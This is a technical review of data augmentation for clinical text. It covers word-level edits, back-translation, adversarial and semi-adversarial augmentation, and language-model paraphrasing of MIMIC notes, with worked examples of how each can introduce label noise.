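# Data augmentation for clinical text: synthetic records, paraphrase generation and the risks of label noise

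## Why clinical text is scarce and how datasets are enlarged

Data augmentation adds altered or generated examples to a training set. In clinical language processing, which builds software that reads medical records, the training set is usually a collection of real notes, which clinicians wrote about actual patients, with or without the names removed. Each note has a label, which is the answer the software should learn to give. These collections are small, so researchers enlarge them by swapping words in existing notes or by having a language model rewrite whole notes or write new ones. A synthetic note is one written by a model, which is called the generator. The downstream model is the classifier or extractor that learns from the enlarged set.

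### What a clinical note looks like

Discharge summaries are long narratives that cover the reason for admission, the hospital stay and the instructions for afterwards, as Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, describe them. Radiology reports are more structured and usually follow a template. A chest X-ray report typically has four parts: indication, comparison, findings and impression. Nursing notes record a shift as it goes, often in fragments. An invented note, much shorter than a real discharge summary, gives the flavour:

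> 72F, hx CHF, adm w/ SOB x3d. CXR: no PNA. IV furosemide 40 mg, improved. D/c home day 4.

Written out in full, the note describes a 72-year-old woman with a history of congestive heart failure who came in after three days of shortness of breath. Her chest X-ray showed no pneumonia, she improved on an intravenous diuretic, and she went home on day four.

Software trained on ordinary prose performs poorly on clinical notes. Abbreviations are ambiguous ("d/c" can mean discharge or discontinue), and negation often depends on one short word. Clinicians also copy passages forward from earlier notes, so "hx CHF" (history of congestive heart failure) may appear in the notes from five admissions without anyone having rechecked it.

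### Why labelled collections stay small

Privacy law is the most obvious reason clinical text is scarce. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let hospitals share notes only under strict conditions, chiefly de-identification, which means removing names, dates, places and other identifiers. Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text*, a systematic review of 94 articles, that even de-identified notes can point to one person through an unusual combination of events or a phrase such as "the accident was widely reported in the press".

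De-identification is also expensive and complex, which Johnson and colleagues say is often the major barrier to releasing clinical text. Some hospitals conclude that they cannot release even de-identified data. *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness* used two public intensive-care databases and a German one. The researchers withheld the raw German data because they could not rule out re-identification to the standard that German and EU law demand. Those data were time series, and free text is harder to de-identify. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Text Datasets for Medical Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, argue that restricted access holds back clinical AI and makes it harder for researchers with few resources to take part.

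After a hospital releases notes, someone qualified has to read and label them. A gold label is one that a human expert assigned or checked, and expert labelling is slow and costly. In a 2009 competition on extracting medications, the organisers released 696 discharge summaries for development but had labelled only 17 of them, according to n2c2's *Data Sets*. After submitting their systems, the contestants labelled 251 of the 547 test summaries.

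Rare conditions are a separate problem that more money does not fix, because a hospital that saw six cases of a disease has only six patients' notes to label.

### MIMIC, i2b2 and the usual tasks

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), one of two collections that recur throughout this literature, comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its current text module holds 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports. Johnson and colleagues replaced identifying information with three underscores. Nursing notes appear only in earlier releases, such as the one that *Accessing the public MIMIC-II intensive care relational database for clinical research* describes. Researchers get access after completing a training course and signing an agreement.

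MIMIC's size is a little misleading because its notes come without expert annotations. The notes do link to the rest of the hospital record, so diagnosis codes and patient outcomes can serve as labels. These labels take little extra work to obtain, but a billing code is a poor substitute for a careful reading of the note. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* that MIMIC-IV's terms also prohibit uploading the notes to closed commercial models such as GPT-4, which limits the tools available for paraphrasing them.

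The i2b2 collections (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) came out of a series of competitions that began in 2006 and that Harvard Medical School now runs under the name n2c2. These notes have expert labels, so the sets are smaller: 502 summaries labelled for smoking status, 1,237 for obesity, 310 for the timing of events, and 1,304 records from only 296 patients for heart disease risk. The 2018 set on adverse drug events has 505 summaries, all drawn from MIMIC, so the two collections overlap. Users may not pass copies on, and under the n2c2 agreement they must state a specific purpose and promise not to re-identify anyone.

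*A Scoping Review of Publicly Available Language Tasks* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2021) found 47 public clinical tasks published between 2007 and 2021. MIMIC supplied the text for 15 of them. The hospitals involved were mostly large academic centres, and none of the papers describing the tasks justified its sample size.

Three tasks matter most for augmentation. Entity recognition means marking the words that name diseases, drugs or tests. It was the most common task in that review, with 11 of the 47. In the invented note, a model should mark "CHF", "SOB", "PNA" and "furosemide". Outcome prediction means predicting what happens to the patient next, such as whether the woman returns to hospital within 30 days. ICD coding means assigning standard diagnosis and procedure codes from the International Classification of Diseases, here I50.9 for heart failure.

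The task determines which kinds of augmentation are easy. A label for the whole note, such as an outcome or a code, still applies after the note is rewritten, but an entity label is tied to specific words at a specific position, and a rewrite moves or replaces them. About half of the tasks that Gao and colleagues reviewed (24 of 47) use word-level labels.

### Three families of augmentation

Suppose the invented note has two labels: heart failure present, pneumonia absent.

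**Altering words** leaves most of the note alone:

> 72F, hx CHF, adm w/ dyspnea x3d. CXR: no PNA. IV furosemide 40 mg, better. D/c home day 4.

Easy Data Augmentation, a common method, creates new notes through four operations: replacing a word with a synonym, inserting a synonym at a random position, swapping two words, and deleting a word. Each new note keeps the original label. Synonyms traditionally come from a dictionary such as WordNet or a medical vocabulary, but a language model can supply them where no suitable dictionary exists. In *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes*, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o carried out the four operations in Spanish and produced a corpus about three times the original size. The method requires few resources but adds little variety, since every new note has the same facts in much the same order.

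**Paraphrasing** rewrites the note from start to finish, and the result is a rephrased note:

> A 72-year-old woman with a history of congestive heart failure presented with three days of shortness of breath. Chest X-ray showed no pneumonia. She improved on intravenous furosemide 40 mg and went home on day 4.

A paraphrase should keep the medical facts fixed while changing the wording and sentence structure, and how much to change is a design choice. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) compares its own method with a plain instruction to rephrase without changing medical information, the same instruction given to a biomedical model, a method that alters only writing style, and a synonym-substitution baseline. The rewrite above is easier to read than the original, but this is not obviously an improvement, because the downstream model will have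 to process notes that contain shorthand like "adm w/ SOB".

**Generating from a label** starts with no note at all. The prompt asks for a patient with heart failure and without pneumonia:

> 81M, known HFrEF, 1 wk leg swelling, can't lie flat. CXR clear. IV bumetanide, d/c to rehab day 6.

Only the labels are fixed. The patient, symptoms, drugs and course are all invented, so this family can supply presentations that no note in the collection contains. It depends on what the generator knows, and Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, observe that rare conditions are where the generator has seen the fewest examples and is most prone to stereotype. A variant writes the text first and labels it afterwards. For word-level labels the generator can emit the text and the marked words together: in one of their Hebrew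 case studies GPT-4o-mini wrote 518 discharge summaries with 1,222 marked passages, and a check confirmed that each passage appeared word for word in its summary. (Apartsin and Aperstein keep the term "augmentation" for transforming existing text and treat generation separately. Many other writers use it for both.)

### Label noise

Label noise means training examples whose label does not match what the text says. Random deletion can produce one in a single step:

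> 72F, hx CHF, adm w/ SOB x3d. CXR: PNA. IV furosemide 40 mg, improved. D/c home day 4.
>
> Label: pneumonia absent

Deleting "no" from "CXR: no PNA" makes the text report pneumonia while the label still marks it as absent. A model trained on this example learns to read "CXR: PNA" as meaning no pneumonia. Apartsin and Aperstein count preserving gold labels as an advantage of transforming existing text, but the labels stay correct only if the edit leaves intact the words they depend on.

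Paraphrasing introduces label noise when the model drops or changes a fact, and generation does so when the text departs from the prompt, which is hard to spot in fluent prose. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues give the example of a synthetic record that mixes up hypertension and hypotension in the same patient, which would make it unsuitable for training a classifier. How much such errors harm a downstream model depends on how many there are and whether they are all biased in the same direction.

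### F1, AUC and perplexity

Take 100 real notes, of which 10 report pneumonia. A model flags 12 notes and is right about 8. Its precision, the share of flagged notes that are correct, is 8/12 or 0.67. Its recall, the share of pneumonia notes it found, is 8/10 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Plain accuracy would be 94%, which sounds better than it is, since a model that never flags anything gets 90%.

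There are two ways to average F1 over several labels. Suppose the same notes include 2 cases of sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, and the model misses both without raising any false alarms, so its F1 for sarcoidosis is 0. Macro F1, the mean of the labels' F1 scores, is 0.36. Micro F1, which is calculated from the pooled decisions for all labels, is 0.67. Reporting only micro F1 can hide complete failure on the rare conditions that motivated the augmentation.

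AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC) is calculated without choosing a cut-off for flagging notes. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen pneumonia note higher than a randomly chosen note without pneumonia. There are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, so if the model ranks 810 of them correctly, its AUC is 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If a model gives the three words of "no acute distress" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text, but not necessarily correct text, because "CXR: PNA" may be as predictable as its opposite, "CXR: no PNA".

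### Why the test notes have to be real

Studies of synthetic notes differ in what the downstream model learns from and what it faces in the test.

| Trained on | Tested on | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | How good is the model without augmentation? |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | Can it learn the generator's patterns? |
| Synthetic | Real | Can synthetic notes replace real ones? |
| Real plus synthetic | Real | Does adding synthetic notes help? |

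Augmentation has worked if a model trained on real and synthetic notes outperforms one trained on the real notes alone, when both are tested on the same real notes. The generator must not have access to those test notes, because a paraphrase of one in the training set would reveal the answer to the model.

Testing on synthetic notes cannot show whether a model works on real ones. If a generator mentions swollen ankles in every heart failure note, a model that relies on that detail will score well on more notes from the same generator. One case study in Apartsin and Aperstein nearly demonstrates this. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages in the voice of women recovering from a caesarean section, with the severity of each fixed in the prompt. The same model, with no training on the task, then recovered the severity with a macro F1 of 0.98. This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini applies a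 severity scale in much the same way when reading and writing, but very little evidence about how it would perform on messages from actual patients.

The two authors say that nearly all of their thirteen case studies have this design. In the exception, two reviewers labelled 5,000 real forum questions about medication as critical or general, and GPT-4.1 wrote extra critical questions that were used only for training. On real questions, the macro F1 of a GPT-4.1 classifier rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The survey doesn't report the same comparison for its best models, BioBERT and BlueBERT, so the evidence for augmentation there is limited to one comparison, which used forum questions rather than clinical notes.

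### What the reviews count

No review sorts studies neatly into the three families, but two reviews give a fairly clear general picture. Rao and colleagues examined 59 peer-reviewed biomedical studies from 2020 to April 2025, 78% of them about text. Of the 59 studies, 74.6% prompted a language model, 20.3% fine-tuned one and 5.1% used specialised models. Their search required a language model, so it mostly excluded dictionary-based word swapping. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues searched more broadly and included this method, listing four articles under Easy Data Augmentation, but GPT-type models were dominant in their review too.

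Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues found that researchers most often judge synthetic text by its usefulness in a downstream task. In the Rao review, 44.1% of studies used human assessment, 27.1% used intrinsic measures such as perplexity or similarity to real text, and 13.6% used a language model as judge. About a fifth tested privacy, for instance by trying to tell whether a given patient's record had been given to the generator.

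In their review, Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues conclude that synthetic text can replace real notes only moderately well and works much better as a supplement to them. Yet in the other review, Rao and colleagues classified 40 of the 59 studies as using synthetic data alone for training and 15 as combining it with real data.

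## Replacing words, translating back and forth, and adversarial edits

Before language models could rewrite a whole note, researchers enlarged text datasets with small mechanical edits, and many still do because the edits take almost no effort or computing power. These edits can introduce label noise because no step in the procedure checks whether they changed the words that the label depends on.

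### Easy Data Augmentation

Wei and Zou (2019) introduced Easy Data Augmentation (EDA). For each new copy of a sentence, a program randomly chooses whether to replace *n* words with synonyms, make *n* insertions, make *n* swaps, or delete each word with probability *p*. It takes synonyms from WordNet and never looks them up for stop words such as "the" and "of".

A single setting, α, controls the strength of all four operations. The number of edits is *n* = α × the sentence length, and the probability of deleting each word is *p* = α. At α = 0.1, a 50-word sentence gets five replacements or loses about five words.

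Wei and Zou tested the method on five general-English datasets, including film reviews and customer reviews, with a convolutional and a recurrent neural network. Average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training sentences and from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full datasets. An α of about 0.1 worked well for every operation. Deletion gave some of the largest gains when α was low but severely reduced accuracy when it was high.

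They also checked whether their edits preserved labels. They trained a recurrent network to distinguish pros from cons in product reviews, made nine edited copies of each test sentence, and plotted the network's internal representations of the originals and copies. The copies landed close to their originals, which Wei and Zou took as a sign that most labels still held. This is weak reassurance for clinical text. A network largely insensitive to negation would also put "denies chest pain" right next to "chest pain", so the plot could look just as good even if an edit had changed the label.

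### One deleted word

The sentence "patient denies chest pain" might have the label "chest pain absent". If each word has a 0.1 probability of deletion, "denies" disappears from 10% of copies on average. The chance that nine copies all keep it is 0.9⁹, or 0.39, so there is a 61% chance that at least one copy loses the word but keeps its old label.

That figure assumes that deletion produces all nine copies. EDA as Wei and Zou designed it uses deletion for about one copy in four, which lowers the risk to 2.5% per copy and about 20% over nine. But clinical notes contain many negations. If a discharge summary rules out ten findings with one negating word each, a copy made by deletion has a 65% chance of losing at least one of those words.

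Swapping can do worse damage because the result may still read well. Exchanging two words can turn "denies chest pain, reports nausea" into "reports chest pain, denies nausea", which gets both facts wrong. Insertion does less damage. Its gains varied least with α in Wei and Zou's tests, possibly because it keeps all the original words in their original order.

Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, inserted only punctuation marks. They argue that deletion loses information and so misleads the network, and their method beat EDA on all five classification datasets they tried. The inserted semicolon in "Patient ; denies chest pain" leaves the negation intact. For clinical notes, it would be wise not to insert question marks, since clinicians write "?PNA" for suspected pneumonia.

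### Synonyms from a medical vocabulary

WordNet is a general dictionary and lacks many clinical terms and abbreviations, so synonyms for clinical text usually come from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) instead. The UMLS is a collection of biomedical vocabularies that groups different names for the same concept, so "heart attack" can be replaced with "myocardial infarction".

In *UMLS-based data augmentation for natural language processing of clinical research literature*, Kang, Perotte and colleagues (2021) added UMLS synonyms to EDA and adapted the resulting method, UMLS-EDA, to entity recognition. UMLS-EDA raised the micro F1 of a recurrent tagging network by 5%, 17% and 15% on three entity tasks. The text came from research publications, which are much tidier than hospital notes.

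Abdollahi, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Substituting clinical features using synthetic medical phrases*, replaced terms with their scientific names. Their program splits a note into sentences and passes each one to MetaMap, a tool that matches phrases to UMLS concepts. The program then replaces each matched phrase with the concept's scientific name, producing one new document per original. A second version adds another copy made with WordNet synonyms, which triples the size of the original training set.

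MetaMap makes several mistakes in the paper's own example. The input describes "a swift response from nk cells" and a molecule called "il 12". The output correctly expands "nk" to "natural killer", but it changes "swift" to "family apodidae", the family of birds that swifts belong to, and "il 12" to "illinois (geographic location) 12".

One test used i2b2 notes labelled for coronary artery disease, 170 for training and 256 for testing. The macro F1 of a recurrent network rose from 85.5 with the original notes to 91.3 with WordNet synonyms, 94.7 with scientific names and 96.4 with both. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that their models work at the level of words and so benefit from meaningful words even in meaningless sentences. That is plausible for this kind of label, because a note that mentions allopurinol, a gout drug, probably belongs to a patient with gout, however the rest of the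 sentence has been changed.

Some of the gain may just come from extra training. Tripling the dataset triples the number of updates in each pass through the data, and the unaugmented models look undertrained. One of them, a hierarchical attention network, averaged 56.1 on the same task with a standard deviation of 18.8 over 30 runs.

The method also did not improve results for the hardest condition, hypertriglyceridemia (high blood fats), which was recorded in only 37 training notes in the i2b2 obesity collection. The convolutional network scored about 48.7 for this condition with every version of the training data. The test set had 25 positive and 461 negative notes, and a classifier that labels every note "absent" gets the same score. Augmentation helped a great deal with asthma, but the best augmented run scored 91.5, well below the 97.8 that a rule-based system achieved in 2009.

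### Back-translation and masked words

Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back. "Patient denies chest pain" might become "el paciente niega dolor en el pecho" in Spanish and return as "the patient denies pain in the chest". This changes the wording and word order more than EDA does, and a competent translation system will normally keep the negation. *Improving long COVID-related text classification* used back-translation as a baseline, with one pretrained model translating English into French and another translating the French back.

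Back-translation is weakest on shorthand. The translation system has to choose one meaning for an ambiguous abbreviation such as "d/c", and even when the choice is correct, the abbreviation may well come back written out in full.

Masked-word prediction uses a model such as BERT, which was trained on a large body of text to fill in blanks. If the last word of "patient denies chest pain" is hidden, the model may predict "discomfort" or "tightness", which are both good replacements. But if "denies" is hidden, it may predict "reports", which fits the sentence just as well and reverses its meaning. Conditional BERT reduces this risk by using the label as well as the surrounding words to predict the missing one. How much this helps depends on the label. The label "chest pain absent" should make the model less likely to predict "reports". The label "cardiology" doesn't favor either verb, but it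 remains correct whichever one the model predicts.

### Adversarial edits and medical specialties

An adversarial example is a text altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation*, tested whether such texts make good training data. The task was to assign a patient note to one of 18 medical specialties. They used a public Kaggle dataset and dropped every specialty with fewer than 30 notes, which left 3,140 notes spread very unevenly across the specialties. They augmented only the training portion.

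Their semi-adversarial method starts from a classifier trained on the original notes and then works through each note:

1. Estimate how much each word matters to the prediction, using the gradient of the classifier's error, and rank the words. Ignore stop words.
2. Take the top *t* words and find up to *k* close WordNet synonyms for each. Trying every combination would mean *kᵗ* versions, so sample only *k* × *t* of them. The best setting for *t* was 3, and raising *k* above 20 brought no clear benefit. With those values the program tries 60 combinations out of 8,000.
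3. Keep a version if it lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct specialty, then move on to the next *t* words.
4. Discard the final version, the one that changes the classifier's answer.

Suppose the classifier is 92% confident that a note belongs to cardiology. Replacing three words lowers its confidence to 75%, replacing three more lowers it to 55%, and replacing another three changes the prediction to neurology. The first two altered versions go into the training set as cardiology notes, whereas an ordinary adversarial method would use only the third.

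Zhang and colleagues compared this with four other kinds of augmentation, keeping the augmented set the same size. The downstream model was BioBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on biomedical text.

| Training data for BioBERT | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes only | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| With WordNet synonyms | 80.3 | 80.8 |
| With replacements by word-vector similarity | 80.9 | 80.4 |
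| With masked-word prediction (conditional BERT) | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| With fully adversarial examples (TextFooler) | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| With semi-adversarial examples | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| With semi-adversarial examples and noun weighting | 87.7 | 88.2 |

Accuracy is safer to rely on than F1 in these results. The paper describes its F1 as micro-averaged, but micro precision and micro recall must be equal when every note has exactly one label, and here they differ. The reported F1 of 86.9 is also inconsistent with the precision and recall beside it, which give an F1 of 85.0.

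The paper's main result, in the bottom row, combines augmentation with noun weighting, which adjusts the classifier's output according to how typical the note's nouns are of each specialty (for example, "stomach" for gastroenterology). Without noun weighting, the semi-adversarial method is only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than masked-word prediction on a single split of the data, which is too small a difference to show that the more elaborate method is better.

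The full combination raised the accuracy of all four classifiers, from 65.2% to 79.1% for a convolutional network, from 70.5% to 81.6% for an LSTM (a recurrent network), from 69.4% to 83.9% for BERT and from 73.0% to 87.7% for BioBERT.

Zhang and colleagues say fully adversarial examples failed because the edits had changed the correct labels and distorted the classifier's decision boundaries. An adversarial example only shows that the classifier changed its prediction. If the text still describes a cardiology patient, the original label is correct and the example should be useful. But the attack searches for any substitution that changes the prediction, and one easy way to do that is to replace the words that made the text a cardiology note. The search therefore tends to select edits that make the label wrong. Stopping early avoids the worst of them. This explanation is likely but unproven,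 because the study reports no manual check of the edited notes and the drop was only about one point.

Training on near-misses made the classifier harder to fool. When TextFooler altered up to 10% of the words in test notes, the original BioBERT's accuracy fell to 20.1%, while the final model's was 65.7%. The final model had been trained on much the same kind of edit, since TextFooler also replaces words with similar ones. With DeepWordBug, which misspells words, the difference was smaller, at 37.4% for the original model and 59.6% for the final one.

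### Suicidal behaviour in short Spanish notes

*Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* uses a much harder dataset. Its 374 records come from a screening platform in Mexico and contain brief answers to intake questions, averaging 32 to 42 words depending on the class. Specialists labelled 279 as suicide attempt, 48 as planning, 36 as ideation and only 11 as no suicidal behaviour.

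The first task was to separate those 11 from the other 363. One arm used the original records alone. A second added the EDA copies made by language models and back-translations through nine randomly chosen languages. A third added synthetic answers that GPT-4o wrote for a given diagnosis, about 7,000 before the researchers removed malformed ones. The final arm combined all of these. Augmented text went only into the training folds. The scores are macro F1. BETO is a Spanish version of BERT.

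| Model | Original | With EDA and back-translation | With synthetic answers | Final protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Support vector machine | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | – | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| BETO | – | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Labelling all 374 records as suicidal would also score 0.49. By that standard, the support vector machine learned nothing useful from either the original data or the data augmented using EDA with back-translation.

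The score of 0.67 did not hold under the final protocol, which kept all 11 real negative records for testing. The model's only training examples of "no suicidal behaviour" were therefore synthetic records from GPT-4o, and it recognised about one of the 11 real ones. With so few negatives, classifying two or three more correctly would be enough to raise the score from 0.53 to 0.67, so neither score is strong evidence.

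The second task was to distinguish ideation, planning and attempt. Here the study compared only the original data with everything combined, and did not test EDA separately. The random forest improved from 0.21 to 0.28 and the support vector machine from 0.27 to 0.31. BETO scored 0.36 both times.

The bigger problem may be that the original text lacks the evidence for its label, so an edit has no evidence to preserve. One patient's answer to a question about self-image was "Angry, explosive and prone to tantrums". The specialists who assigned the labels had a full interview and a validated risk scale. When five specialists saw only the text of 20 real records, their macro F1 was 0.29 on the first task and 0.15 on the second.

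### Which edits suit which tasks

Almost any light edit is acceptable when the label describes the general subject of a note, such as its specialty. Many words in the note indicate the label, so it can remain correct even if a few are removed or replaced.

Labels for whether a finding is present or absent need much more care. Deletion and swapping are poor choices unless the program protects negation words ("no", "denies", "without") and the terms they apply to. Masked-word prediction needs the same protection for negations. Punctuation insertion is safer, and so are synonyms from a medical vocabulary if someone checks a sample for replacements based on the wrong meaning of a word, such as the names of birds or Midwestern states. Ashofteh Barabadi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted generative data augmentation for automatic metastases detection from free-text radiology reports*, warn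 that EDA, synonym replacement and back-translation often introduce label noise. Their own labels recorded whether metastases were present or absent in a given organ.

Entity recognition has a different difficulty, because each word has its own tag. The tags still line up if "chest pain" becomes "thoracic pain", but a replacement with a different number of words requires the program to rewrite them, and a swap can also split an entity. *Combining data augmentation and domain information with TENER model*, a paper on detecting clinical events, rules out edits that alter sentence structure and instead replaces words within a fixed sentence frame. Back-translation is the least suitable method, since the tagged words can return in a different form and position.

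Protecting key terms is also useful when scoring how similar two clinical sentences are in meaning. *ALBERT-Based Self-Ensemble Model With Semisupervised Learning and Data Augmentation* used a version of EDA that replaces and deletes words but leaves medical proper nouns alone, and the correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.88 to 0.92.

### Do pretrained models still benefit?

Wei and Zou expected little gain for pretrained models such as BERT, and cited an earlier result in which EDA made a negligible difference to one such model. A model pretrained on millions of biomedical abstracts has already learned that "dyspnea" and "shortness of breath" appear in similar contexts, so it learns very little from a copy that swaps them.

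Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Text classification models for assessing the completeness of randomized controlled trial publications*, trained PubMedBERT, a BERT model pretrained on biomedical literature, to recognise which item of a reporting checklist a sentence covers. Their 50 annotated articles contained few examples of several items. Adding training text made with EDA, UMLS-EDA or either of two GPT-4 methods left the best model's micro F1 at 0.71. In a simpler version of the model that was given only the sentence itself, UMLS-EDA raised micro F1 from 0.64 to 0.66. None of the differences was statistically significant. EDA and UMLS-EDA performed no worse than GPT-4's rephrasing, even though they garbled the meaning of sentences and the rephrasing largely kept it.

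Kang and colleagues compared augmentation with BERT pretraining, which limits the relevance of their results as a counterexample here. Their augmented recurrent network scored 0.66 on an entity task, against 0.63 for the same network with BERT pretraining. On sentence classification, augmentation scored 0.84 and BERT pretraining 0.82. These results make augmentation a low-compute alternative to a 2018-era pretrained model, which is less useful now that pretrained models are widely available.

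The specialty study is the exception, with WordNet synonyms adding seven points to BioBERT's accuracy. Some specialties in that study had only a few dozen notes, which left plenty of room to improve. The augmented runs also involved more training, because they made the same ten passes over a larger dataset. Zhang and colleagues report no control run that repeated the original notes, so it is hard to say how much the new wording contributed.

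The amount of real data probably matters more than the choice of edit. Even with language-model paraphrases, Ashofteh Barabadi and colleagues saw gains for BERT on their two smaller datasets but none on the one with 5,265 training reports. For a pretrained model with a few thousand labelled notes, word-level edits are unlikely to be worth the risk of label noise. They are worth trying with a few dozen notes per class, compared against a baseline that repeats the real notes equally often. All the pretrained models trained on augmented data in these experiments belong to the BERT family, so the results are weak evidence about fine-tuning today's much larger language models.

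## Paraphrasing millions of hospital notes with language models

Rephrasing notes with a language model varies the text far more than swapping synonyms does, and it rarely produces garbled sentences. But a rephrased note can omit a diagnosis or state a suspected one as confirmed, and still read as though a competent doctor wrote it.

### From pretraining text to 4.6 million rephrased notes

Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Rephrasing Electronic Health Records for Pretraining Clinical Language Models*, applied the method to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. They took the idea from earlier work on rephrasing web pages. Four small models, each with under 10 billion parameters, rewrote discharge summaries from MIMIC-III in chunks of about 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Liu and Nguyen then pretrained clinical language models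 on the output. Rephrasing errors do less harm in pretraining than in training on labelled notes. If a rewrite drops a diagnosis, the model loses that information, but it isn't trained on a label that contradicts the text.

A follow-up project in May 2026 rephrased 4.6 million MIMIC notes and released the output as a corpus called MIMIC-Ext-SynNotes. The researchers locally ran small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They prompted the models for a diverse paraphrase in high-quality English, in the style of notes by medical professionals, and did not mention any prediction task.

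Each model rephrased the notes in two ways. In the first, it rewrote the whole note at once. In the second, a program split the note into chunks of about 150 words, and the model rewrote each chunk without access to the rest.

Whether notes were rewritten whole or in chunks affected their length as well as their content. Notes split into 2.3 chunks on average, so a typical original had perhaps 340 words. Notes rewritten whole averaged 260 to 289 words, depending on the model. Notes rewritten in chunks averaged 315 words with Qwen, 376 with Mistral and 482 with Llama. These models tend to condense a whole note without being asked to summarize it.

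### Factual precision and recall

To find out what the paraphrases had lost or added, the SynNotes researchers split notes into atomic facts, which are statements too small to divide further. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the splitting. For example, "There is a dense consolidation in the left lower lobe" becomes five facts: there is a consolidation, it is dense, it is on the left, it is in a lobe, and it is in the lower part of the left lung. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether one version of a note fully supported each fact from the other. (The researchers reached both models through a cloud service, following the guidelines of PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC.)

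Two scores follow from these judgments:

factual precision = facts in the rephrased note that the original supports / all facts in the rephrased note

factual recall = facts in the original that the rephrased note supports / all facts in the original

The invented note about the 72-year-old woman contains roughly ten facts: her age, her sex, her history of heart failure, the shortness of breath, its three-day duration, the X-ray without pneumonia, the intravenous furosemide, the 40 mg dose, her improvement, and the discharge home on day 4. Suppose a model rewrites it like this:

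> A woman with a history of congestive heart failure presented with shortness of breath. She improved on intravenous furosemide and oxygen.

The new version has six facts, and the original supports all of them except the oxygen, so factual precision is 5/6, or 0.83. The new version keeps five of the original's ten facts, so factual recall is 0.50.

Nearly everything in Llama's whole-note paraphrases of long notes was correct (precision 0.904), but they omitted more than two thirds of the original content (recall 0.309). Splitting the notes into chunks raised recall to 0.794. Precision fell to 0.868, probably because a chunk often lacks the context needed to understand it. For example, a list of drugs may be in one chunk and the reasons for prescribing them in another, so the model has to infer what is missing.

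These four figures come from five discharge summaries of more than 2,000 words each. The fact-checking covered 25 notes in total, because one long pair could take more than 500 calls to Gemini. The rise in recall is so large that it is probably real, and results on ICD coding are consistent with it. The drop in precision is much smaller, and one or two unusual notes could account for it.

### What the models got wrong

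Most of the unsupported facts came from misreading the clinical context. The others involved times, measurements or outright invention.

| Type of error | Rephrased note | Original note |
|---|---|---|
| Misread context | An MRI confirmed a subacute infarction | The infarction was likely but unconfirmed |
| Confused time | The patient is a former smoker | The patient still smokes |
| Confused measurement | Respiratory rate of 142 a minute | 142 was a blood pressure reading |
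| Invented treatment | Iron supplements treated the anaemia | The patient only had an iron-binding test |
| Invented name | Mr. John Doe | The name had been removed |

De-identification probably encourages the last kind of error, since it leaves gaps where names and dates used to be, which a fluent paraphrase has to fill or write around. An invented name is harmless for most tasks, but the smoking error would make a gold label wrong in the i2b2 smoking collection, which separates current smokers from past ones.

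A person would easily catch the measurement error, because nobody breathes 142 times a minute. In another note, the model combined the respiratory rate with a misquoted oxygen saturation and reported a blood pressure of 18/97. Clinicians often write vital signs as a series of unlabeled numbers, so a model that expands them into sentences has to match each number to the right measurement.

### Which predictions held up

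SynNotes next tested how much useful information the paraphrases retained by comparing a classifier trained and tested on real notes with classifiers trained and tested on each model's paraphrases. The labels always came from the hospital record, so no generator could influence them. This makes the test more informative than most tests on synthetic text, but it does not show how well a classifier trained on paraphrases would perform on real notes.

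| Notes used for training and testing | Mortality AUC | Readmission AUC | ICD micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.564 |
| Llama, whole notes | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.458 |
| Mistral, whole notes | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.522 |
| Qwen, whole notes | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.452 |
| Llama, chunks | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.539 |
| Mistral, chunks | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.549 |
| Qwen, chunks | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.519 |

Predictions of death in hospital were as good with rephrased notes as with real ones. A fourth task was to predict the diagnosis-related group (DRG), the single billing category that covers a whole stay. Accuracy was 0.29 to 0.32 with rephrased notes and about 0.31 with real ones.

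The readmission result is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier scored only 0.63 on real notes, so there was little predictive information for paraphrasing to remove. The 95% confidence interval, 0.57 to 0.69, is also wide enough that the test could have missed a moderate loss.

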